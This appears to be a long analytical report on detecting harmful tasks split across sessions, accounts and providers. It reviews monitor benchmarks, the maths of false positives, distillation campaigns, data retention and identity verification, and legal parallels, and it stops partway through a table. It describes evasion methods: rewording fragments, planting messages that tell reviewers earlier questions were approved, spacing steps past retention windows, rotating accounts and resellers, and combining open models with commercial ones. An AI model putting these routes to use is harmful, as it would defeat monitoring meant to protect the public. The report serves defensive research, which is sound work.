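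The probe's training is also designed to avoid flagging conversations too early. If two conversations begin identically and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening, because half of its examples with that opening are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues gave very little weight to points where the probe predicts no harm, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless in both conversations and react only when they diverge.

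The 0.05% refusal rate and the 10% false positive rate in the monitoring benchmark measure different things. The refusal rate is per query, which amounts to at most about 0.75% for a conversation of 15 exchanges. The classifiers also cover a narrow group of subjects that most users never mention, while the monitors in the benchmark had to recognise many kinds of misuse.

The security tests do not directly show how well the system detects split tasks either. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious vulnerability, but they were looking for jailbreaks that would work on a range of forbidden questions. Having the whole conversation as context should help against a task split over several turns, but Cunningham and colleagues did not measure how much it helps when every reply looks harmless.

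### What a new session hides

Suppose the treasure-hunt visitor asks for the row, closes the chat, and asks for the column in a new one. A monitor that judges words now has only a question about a column, and a monitor that judges actions has only a reply that names one. Either might give it a 3, as it would have given the first question alone. A better monitor would lack the same evidence. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tests this harder case with *DecompBench* by clearing the agent's history between steps, to imitate someone who uses a different account for each.

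Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the lead agent when it gives each step to a different assistant agent, because the lead agent's run contains every request. A company can do this only if it operates the lead agent, and Anthropic did not operate the one in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

Some products carry a little information from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including its stored memory and connected files. If the chatbot had saved a note that the prize is in row 3, the check on the next conversation could consider it. A second account would not have that note, so the provider would need a detector that keeps its own evidence between sessions.

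## Detecting split tasks across sessions and accounts

A detector that works across sessions has to store information from each one. It could store every message and have a language model read the whole record, but that is expensive, and the model can miss a few important messages among hundreds of ordinary ones. Researchers have tested four more selective designs. A detector can keep only the most suspicious messages, track what each user has obtained on a checklist, link related events in a graph, or compare the likely purposes of requests without knowing who sent them.

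### Keeping the most suspicious messages

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether a detector does better with the whole record or with a selection from it. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, has 26 multi-session attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios are ordinary work, and half resemble attacks, for example because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request for approval.

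Three detectors used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session separately and flagged the scenario if any session looked bad. The second read everything at once. The third read only 50 messages that a ranking program had picked as unusual. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model reword the attack sessions that the per-session detector had flagged, but keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses.

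| What the detector read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Ordinary work flagged | Attack-like work flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Everything at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Each of the original attacks had at least one session that looked suspicious by itself, so they were not a hard test of splitting. The reworded attacks are closer to a properly split task. On those, the detector that read the full record did no better than the one that read single sessions. No record filled more than 15% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), so the model had not run out of room. Azarafrooz attributes the result to ordinary messages outweighing the suspicious ones. In six reworded scenarios,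 the per-session detector flagged a session, but the full-record detector classified the whole record as routine.

Together, the three detectors caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. However, a company that acted on a flag from any of them would also act on all their false alarms, which would affect at least nine of the 14 attack-like scenarios.

Azarafrooz warns that there were too few scenarios to establish more than the direction of the differences between detectors. All the models came from Anthropic, and nobody had tried to improve the prompts.

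If a detector reads old messages, an attacker can write one to mislead it. For example, the treasure-hunt visitor could finish with a message telling any reviewer that the earlier questions were part of an approved test. CSTM-Bench includes attacks that end this way, and counts an attack as missed if the detector withdraws its flag.

### Keeping a checklist

Selecting messages is risky because a detector may not be able to tell which ones will matter later. A question about locker rows looks trivial until the same person asks about columns, and by then the detector may have discarded it. Isak and Dressman designed Magnet to avoid this by recording what each user has obtained:

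1. Experts list the parts that someone would need for each forbidden task.
2. After every session, a language model reads the AI system's outputs, but not the user's messages, and marks which parts they supplied.
3. Magnet adds these marks to the user's permanent record.
4. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of the parts for any one task.

If $v_j$ is a list of ones and zeros for the parts supplied in session $j$, the user's record after $n$ sessions is

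$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ puts a one wherever either list has a one. In the treasure hunt, the parts might be the row, the column and the way to open a locker. A session about the row gives (1, 0, 0), one about the cloakroom gives (0, 0, 0), and one about the column gives (0, 1, 0). The record is then (1, 1, 0), or two parts out of three. Asking about the row ten more times would not change it.

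Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a per-session detector and with a compression detector, which kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the forbidden parts. All three used Gemini 3.5 Flash on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. The paper reports percentages, but if exactly half the scenarios were attacks, these counts reproduce them:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged | Recall | Precision | F1 |
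|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-session | 75 of 168 | 3 of 168 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 121 of 168 | 7 of 168 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 126 of 168 | 6 of 168 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

Magnet's lead over compression therefore comes from catching five more attacks and raising one fewer false alarm, a difference that could easily be chance. It caught 51 more attacks than the per-session detector. The test is good evidence for looking across sessions, but weak evidence for a checklist over a selection of messages.

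A second test favours the checklist more. The researchers copied the messages of one attack session many times to crowd the other sessions out of the 20-message selection. In a sample of 100 attacks, compression's recall was 59% without extra copies, 71% with 15 copies and 43% with 25. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%. A checklist ignores copies by design, so that variation presumably comes from the model that fills it in. Some of the variation in the compression results is probably noise too, but the fall at 20 copies or more makes sense because that many copies can fill the whole selection.

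Magnet's permanent record could cause trouble for honest users. A steward who looks after the lockers all summer will eventually ask about rows, columns and locks, and Magnet never removes a mark. Adding harmless sessions to the attack scenarios barely affected any of the detectors, but that result doesn't show what happens to someone whose job overlaps with a forbidden task. The company could delete marks after a few months, which would help the steward but also an attacker willing to wait.

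The experts also have to think of an attack before Magnet can detect it. Some of the "harmless" scenarios were failed attacks, so a few of the six false alarms may have been useful warnings.

### Linking events in a graph

Magnet groups sessions by user ID, so it cannot connect two accounts. A graph can connect them through what they both access. If one agent writes the winning row in a file and an agent on another account opens that file, the file links the two events.

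Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, built such a detector from reports of 24 real cyber campaigns. They split each campaign into four to 16 fragments and reworded them until a judge that read each one separately accepted them. They then ran the fragments in an isolated test environment to check that the attack still worked.

Each point in the graph is an event in which a tool was used, such as opening a file. The software links two events if one is the result of the other, if they occur in the same session, or if they involve the same file, web address or computer. Sharing a resource that many people use, such as a temporary folder, counts for less. An attacker could avoid these links by starting new sessions and inventing a new name for every file, so the researchers also proposed linking events whose instructions are nearly identical. The software treats each connected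 group as a possible attack, and a classifier scores the events in it.

Four kinds of graph neural network, which combine information from linked events, reached F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96. Three simpler classifiers reached 0.88 to 0.91 using the same description of each event, including a summary of its immediate neighbours. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from the links rather than the more elaborate networks.

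The main reason for doubt is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless sessions, with invented tool results, while the attack sessions came from real runs in the test environment. The classifiers may therefore have learned partly to recognise invented data. In an early version, the harmless sessions were all unconnected, which made them almost trivial to tell apart from the attacks. The researchers then matched several features, such as number of steps and file length, but they acknowledge that other differences may remain.

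The scores for individual campaigns were also much lower. For each campaign, the researchers combined its attack events with all the harmless test events. On a campaign with only 16 fragments in the original data, the best network had an accuracy of 94.7% but an F1 of 0.063. Almost all the events in that test were harmless, so 94.7% accuracy means that the network wrongly flagged about 5% of them. These false flags outnumbered the correct ones so heavily that precision was only about 3%.

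FragBench gives a group of events the score of its most suspicious member, so a 5% false-positive rate per event would mean a higher rate per group. The attack runs averaged 39 tool calls. A harmless group of that size would have about an 86% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster in fewer groups, but the paper reports results only per event.

### Matching requests from unknown users

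A graph needs something to link requests by, but a careful attacker could use a new account for every question and never touch the same file twice. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes this worst case. Its system receives an anonymous stream of requests from all users and has to find fragments that serve the same harmful goal.

TwinGate turns each request into two vectors, or lists of numbers. The vector $s$ represents the request's literal meaning. The vector $z$ comes from a model trained to put fragments of the same harmful goal close together and keep harmless requests away from them. Asking which row the prize is in and asking how the lockers open have different literal meanings, but their $z$ vectors should be close after this training.

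When request number $t$ arrives, TwinGate first looks for an earlier request with almost the same literal meaning. If there is one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it blocks the request if

$$\max_{j<t} \; z_t \cdot z_j > \tau,$$

where the dot product measures how similar two vectors are and $\tau$ is a threshold. It stores the new vectors in either case. The first fragment of an attack normally gets through because there is nothing to match it with.

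The researchers built a dataset of 3.62 million requests, with 8,681 harmful goals, and tested TwinGate on goals it had not seen in training. It blocked at least one fragment for more than 76% of these goals and blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first blocked fragment was at position 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Recall fell from 77% to 51% when TwinGate required three earlier matches instead of one.

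TwinGate also worked well against attackers who adapted. An automated attacker that succeeded 99% of the time without a defence succeeded 9% of the time against TwinGate, partly because TwinGate kept the attacker's failed attempts in memory, which made later ones easier to recognise. Rewording every fragment raised the attacker's success rate to 16%, and giving it a full copy of the detector raised the rate to 18%.

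The false positive rate is per request, so a user who sends 50 harmless requests could have up to a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors are independent. A wrongful block matters less than a wrongful ban because the user loses one answer, not the account. But the rate was measured on general collections of questions and instructions, so people who work near a forbidden subject would probably get blocked more often.

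Without user identities, TwinGate can also mistake strangers' unrelated requests for parts of one task. Suppose one visitor asks for the winning row, and an hour later a steward asks how to open a jammed locker. TwinGate may block the steward, even though neither person has both pieces. With millions of users, many pairs of strangers will happen to ask questions that fit together.

Memory is another limit. A graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory can hold about six million requests. At 1,000 requests a second, the rate in one test of TwinGate, it would fill up in 100 minutes, and an attacker could wait longer than that. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests, and it performed almost as well when it kept one entry for every four requests. At that ratio, a month of traffic would still need more than 100 of these processors for each of the two sets of vectors.

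### Why most flags would be false

If a company used one of these detectors to find offenders, almost all the users it flagged could be innocent. Assuming half of its test scenarios were harmless, Magnet flagged six of 168 harmless scenarios, a false positive rate of 3.6%. Isak and Dressman do not work out what this would mean for a large service. If a service had ten million users, 100 of whom were splitting up forbidden tasks, and Magnet performed as it did in the test, it would flag 75 offenders and about 360,000 innocent users.

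Suppose the company has 50 reviewers who can each examine 20 accounts a day, and recall stays at 75%:

| False positive rate | Innocent users flagged | Flags per real offender | Time to review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.6% | 360,000 | 4,800 | 360 working days |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 270 | 20 working days |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 14 | 1 working day |

At a false positive rate of 0.2%, the team could just about keep up with the flags. But a reviewer would find a real offender only about once every 13 days, and would probably start to dismiss cases too quickly. For one flag in ten to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.007%, more than 500 times lower than Magnet's. Raising the threshold that far would almost certainly lower recall.

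This test set is too small to confirm such a low rate. The six false alarms are consistent with a true rate between about 1.6% and 7.6%. Even a detector that raised no false alarms would have to be tested on roughly 44,000 harmless users to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.007%.

A second automatic check that kept 80% of the offenders and 1% of the innocent users would leave reviewers with 60 real cases among about 3,660, or less than four days' work. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if one wrongly flagged the steward, the other probably would too.

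The number of offenders matters just as much. With 10,000 offenders instead of 100, Magnet would catch 7,500, and about one flag in 50 would be real. So a detector that is useless for finding a handful of very dangerous users might be reasonable for a common kind of fraud. Whether it is reasonable also depends on what the company does with a flag. Giving 360,000 people slightly more cautious answers for a week might be acceptable, but suspending their accounts would not.

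### How weak signals add up

A detector can also combine many weak signals over time. Suppose a filter flags 2% of an attacker's steps and 1% of an ordinary user's, and the flags are independent. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\% \quad \text{for the attacker, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 40\% \quad \text{for the ordinary user.}$$

If the company acted on any single flag, it would catch most attackers but also accuse two in five ordinary users. Waiting for three flags would reduce that to 1.4% of ordinary users, but the company would then catch only 8% of attackers.

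The filter is nearly useless against a task split into six steps, but longer histories separate attackers from ordinary users much better. Over 5,000 steps, an attacker would collect 100 flags on average and an ordinary user 50. A threshold of 75 would then catch more than 99% of attackers and fewer than one in a thousand ordinary users.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Each flag in this example doubles the odds that a user is an attacker. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, about 17 flags make the odds roughly even. Steps without flags lower the odds a little, so the number needed is slightly higher.

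Real flags are not independent. A steward whose questions resemble a thief's will trigger the filter repeatedly for the same reason, so the tenth flag adds very little evidence to the first. A company that counts each flag as new evidence would become very confident that the steward is a thief.

### Distillation campaigns

The best public evidence on linking accounts comes from unauthorized distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another without permission. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude. Distillation by a competitor is an extreme form of splitting, since it takes millions of answers and each request can look like ordinary work.

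Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of running such campaigns:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with an average of roughly 670 exchanges each. Some of this traffic came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

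Anthropic found the connections partly in the text. Variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic also had evidence that a detector reading only messages would have missed, including shared payment methods, synchronised timing, internet addresses and, in some cases, other companies' observations of the same actors on their own services.

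Detection did not stop distillation. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic observed more than 151 million exchanges that it attributes to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. That is about nine times the total of the three earlier campaigns. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly three million requests a day, or about 850 per account.

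These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They also include only the campaigns it found, so they can't show what share it missed.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers obtain by about 90–99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that these safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. This can make an account less useful to a distiller even if nobody has identified it as fraudulent.

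Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, but doesn't specify whether that is per request or per account. If it is per request, the share of heavy users wrongly blocked at least once could be much higher.

### Finding patterns in aggregate

A company can also look for suspicious patterns before it suspects anyone in particular. Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for this, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation, and software groups similar summaries. The model then writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details, and analysts can browse the groups without reading the conversations.

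Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke its usage policy, but the similar prompts across accounts showed that they were working together. Anthropic removed the network.

Clio works without a checklist of known attacks, so it can show an analyst new kinds of misuse. The analyst still has to interpret each group, because 500 accounts with similar prompts could be a spam network or a class doing the same homework.

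To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. This hides someone with an unusual medical problem, but it would also hide a lone visitor who asks six questions about lockers.

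## What detection requires of identity, stored logs and cooperation between companies

A company can connect the treasure-hunt visitor's questions only if it knows that the same person asked them, still has a record of the first when the second arrives, and can see both. Meeting these conditions requires users to give up some anonymity, companies to store conversations, and competitors to tell each other about their customers when the questions go to different companies.

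### Knowing who is asking

An account may require only an email address, so companies also use other details to link accounts. Every such detail misses some people and wrongly connects others:

| Detail | How someone avoids the link | Who gets linked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Opens another one | Colleagues who share a login |
| Payment card | Pays with a second card | Staff whose employer pays for everyone |
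| Internet address | Connects through another computer | Students on one campus network |
| Identity document | Asks a friend to open the account | Very few people |

Identity documents give the most reliable link, but demanding them from everyone would exclude people who have none and create a valuable target for thieves. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company asks ordinary users for government ID only occasionally. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ask for much more from people who want fewer restrictions on sensitive security work.

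Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue and a Red tier, and OpenAI has separate procedures for individuals and organisations.

| Programme | Who can join | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; organisations also give their registration number |
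| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Staff background checks, company-controlled devices, and proof of security work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems such as power grids; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for individuals | Adults with a paid plan | Identity verification and a physical security key |

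OpenAI's identity verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In its GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement for biology, in which vetted life-science customers would get a less restricted version of the model.

The security requirements exist partly because a verified account is worth stealing. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days, and will stop accepting them in that tier on 15 December 2026. OpenAI requires a passkey that can't be copied off its physical device.

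Anthropic also restricts reselling. A verified security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and under approved arrangements the clients never prompt the model themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let clients prompt the model. With such a product, hundreds of unknown people could use the model under one verified name.

These programmes establish who an applicant is, but show much less about what they intend. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, which leaves little time to investigate an applicant.

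A person who splits a task well may not need verified access, because it removes blocks on requests that look dangerous and each of her fragments looks harmless. The programmes probably help more by identifying honest professionals. Suppose half of the 360,000 innocent users in the earlier Magnet example were security workers who had verified their identities, and the company could clear them all. The detector would still flag 2,400 innocent people for every real offender.

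### How long companies keep conversations

Companies also need a record of the earlier steps. Their normal retention periods vary by product:

| Service | How long the company keeps conversations |
|---|---|
| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years without identifying details if the user allows training |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days |
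| Claude Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days by default |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | Not kept after processing, with narrow exceptions |

Google's policies for its Gemini API gave a period of 55 days in 2025.

Anthropic keeps flagged conversations much longer. *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety systems for up to seven. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same limits for business customers. These longer periods do little to help detect split tasks, because a harmless-looking fragment may never be flagged.

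Under a zero-retention contract, the company discards prompts and replies once it has processed them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want such contracts because they have duties of confidentiality. The contract leaves the company with a stateless filter, which judges each interaction individually. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety checks for these customers work this way.

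Anthropic ended zero retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping that one will work.

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention and previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic then announced a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until that system is ready, eligible organisations may use Fable models internally with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

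Both systems can keep the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated software looks for patterns across interactions. Anthropic's system sends flags to the customer, whose staff review them. OpenAI gives the customer the full alert but also receives the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

Sending flags to the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know, but if the customer is a front for attackers, the flags would warn them that their behaviour looks suspicious. OpenAI's arrangement deals better with dishonest customers, but its staff can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer shares it. Neither announcement explains how a detector would connect two customers who each hold their own records.

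OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. OpenAI says it may then store encrypted logs that humans normally cannot review. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and let staff read it.

A retention period also limits how far apart two steps can be before a detector can no longer link them. If the company deletes everything after 30 days, someone who sends one step every 31 days never has two in the records at once. A six-step task would take 155 days. That delay would ruin many cyberattacks, because the target may fix the weakness in the meantime.

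A company could instead delete the text and keep a short checklist for each user, as Magnet does. This takes little space and would catch the patient attacker, but it would also give the company a permanent record of the sensitive things each person had learned. Someone wrongly accused could no longer point to the original conversation to explain herself.

### Searching stored conversations

A company that keeps everyone's chats to check for misuse later is itself collecting data now and analysing it later, as Google did with location records.

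Anthropic carried out such a search after finding that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
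|---|---:|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate safety testing by others | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 in the last group and 30 of the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Without stored transcripts, Anthropic could only have guessed whether there had been misuse. The result is better evidence about openly harmful chats than about split tasks, since someone could have spread a harmful task over several transcripts that each looked ordinary.

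The privacy objection is that nearly all the people in such a database have done nothing wrong. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and disputes with their employers, and software that detects weapons research could be used just as easily to find union organisers. Verifying users' identities increases the risk because it attaches a reliable name to each conversation.

Short retention limits how much a thief or a future manager could obtain, but only if the company is free to delete. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. The obligation to keep new conversations lasted until late September. The order did not affect business customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

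Aggregation tools such as Anthropic's Clio let analysts study groups of conversations without reading them. The software still has to process the original conversations, and a company that wants to suspend someone must eventually return to that person's account. Aggregation therefore protects people from curious analysts more than from being singled out.

Restricting access protects better against misuse by employees. Anthropic says that by default, none of its staff can read the conversations it retains under the June policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. However, these controls don't stop the company from changing its policy or a court from ordering disclosure.

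Storing data under the customer's own encryption keys gives stronger protection, because the company cannot quietly reopen the data for another purpose. But both companies designed this option for organisations, so bank staff discussing a merger get more protection than a person on a consumer plan describing her symptoms.

Mandatory retention is easiest to justify for the most capable models, because a missed attack could do the most harm and an attacker has the fewest substitutes. Anthropic's rule roughly follows this principle. Storing every business's conversations with a weaker model would be much harder to justify if anyone can download a model with the same abilities.

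### Steps that go to other companies or private models

Even complete logs cover only what the company receives. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the data in Anthropic's threat research probably understates what capable attackers do, because they may choose other providers or open models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

Resold access makes it hard to tell which requests come from the same person, even within one company's service. An illegal reseller buys or steals accounts and passes strangers' requests through them. This may mix fifty people's requests in one account and spread one person's steps over fifty accounts. A detector that groups requests by account would then link steps from unrelated people and miss the connection between steps from the same person.

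The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Underground markets also sell models with their safeguards already defeated, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

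Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If an attacker runs one on her own computer, no provider can log her requests, link them to an account or refuse them. She also may not need to split the task, because the model may not refuse the whole request. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

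Open models are still somewhat less capable than closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates overlap, so they don't show whether the gap has widened since.

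If a closed model can first do a step of an attack in January, attackers can therefore expect to do that step privately by about July or August. Monitoring and verified access give defenders those months to repair weaknesses. That time is valuable, but older abilities are already dangerous. Epoch AI also reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

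An attacker can also combine an open model with a commercial one, as Jones and colleagues did. If the open model can do four steps of a six-step task, the attacker sends only the two hardest to the commercial service, so the provider's detector has only two fragments to analyze instead of six.

The target of a cyberattack may be better able to detect it, because all the steps eventually reach its network, whichever model produced them. The NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that future ones may be stealthier. It also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Relying on the target helps much less with biology, where the work may leave no trace on anyone else's computers until it is too late.

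### What companies can tell each other

If companies cooperated, they could detect some of the tasks that users split between providers. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to AI systems, and worrying new capabilities.

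Cooperation between companies is useful against a known jailbreak or group of attackers, but less so against a treasure-hunt visitor who divides her questions between two companies, because neither has a reason to report her. To catch her, they would have to share weak suspicions about people, most of whom are innocent.

The law makes cooperation between companies difficult. US antitrust law can treat a joint decision by competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott, so companies are safer if they share facts and decide separately what to do. In the EU, a company needs a legal basis to pass on personal data, and data about suspected crimes may get extra protection. A company may also have promised its business customers not to disclose their conversations.

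The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these obstacles. It lets companies exchange technical signs of a cyber threat and gives them some protection from antitrust claims, but they must first remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. A harmless-looking fragment may not qualify as a sign of a threat, and a biology question usually would not. The act lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for only a short period, so companies cannot treat its protection as permanent.

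Companies can share evidence of child sexual abuse images much more easily than evidence of split tasks. US law requires companies to report apparent cases, and OpenAI keeps suspected images for human review even under zero data retention. A reviewer can usually recognise such an image on its own, but has to see the steps of a split task together before any one of them counts as evidence.

Companies could still compare lists of suspected users without handing over whole customer lists, by using a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which reveals only the entries that appear on both lists. Suppose a million people use both services, and each company lists the 1% of them who have obtained one part of a forbidden task. If the two lists were independent, only about 100 people would be on both by chance. In practice there would be more, up to 10,000, because some people's jobs,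 such as a steward's, would lead them to ask both chatbots similar questions.

The method also needs an identifier that is the same at both companies. Comparing email addresses fails if the visitor uses a different one for each service. Comparing passport numbers would work better, but both companies would first have to collect them from all users, including those with only routine questions.

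## Rules that add the steps together or restrict the capability itself

Legislators and judges dealt with split tasks long before AI. Someone with $50,000 in cash could try to avoid a bank report by making six small deposits, and companies could divide a taxable sale or a large merger in much the same way. Most legal remedies add the steps together. AI developers can also leave the dangerous ability out of the model.

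### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank must also count all its domestic branches together, according to eCFR's *Aggregation*. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $6,000 at another in the afternoon triggers a report if the bank knows she made both deposits. Deposits made on a Saturday and the following Monday are also added together, because a weekend deposit counts as received on the next business day.

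A money-transfer company asked FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers these rules, about a customer who had given cash to two of its agents on the same day. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. In its reply, FinCEN cited the test of what the institution knows. Under that test, the company would have to file a report that neither agent could have filed. A drawback of the test is that a company has fewer transactions to add up if its agents never pool their records.

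The rule thus adds up transactions only within one business day at one institution. Someone can still deposit $9,000 on each of two days, or use two banks, without triggering a report. In 1986 Congress therefore made the splitting itself an offence. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, section 5324 of title 31, forbids structuring a transaction with one or more financial institutions to evade a report, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

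The offence has no time window. It depends on whether the customer spaced out her deposits to avoid a report, so two deposits a month apart can break the law and two a day apart may not. Prosecutors therefore have to prove her intent.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much a person who splits up a cash transaction must know about the law to be convicted. Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. The banks had the same duty to report, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000, each from a different bank.

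Ratzlaf admitted that he had meant to avoid the reports, but the Court still reversed his conviction by five votes to four. At that time the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the trial judge had told the jury that it didn't matter whether Ratzlaf knew that splitting was illegal. The majority observed that a business owner might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and that other people might split cash because they fear burglars or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

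After the decision, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence that defendants knew the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress removed the willfulness requirement eight months after the decision. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the person knew about the bank's duty to report and split the transactions to evade it.

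An AI company could write a similar rule against deliberately splitting a forbidden task. It would often have weaker evidence of purpose than prosecutors had against Ratzlaf, who had heard the reporting rule from a casino official. But a refusal can provide the same kind of evidence. Suppose the treasure-hunt chatbot tells a visitor that it can't reveal the winning locker, and she then asks for the row in one session and the column in another. The company can tell from the log that she knew the rule, and her later requests suggest that she meant to get round it. It would have no such evidence about the steward, who never asked for the locker.

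### What happened when investigators relied on the pattern

Tax investigators often acted on much thinner evidence. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reviewed investigations from 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money or property mainly because of structuring. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) gives results for a random sample:

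| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---:|
| Lawful money and no other violation | 231 |
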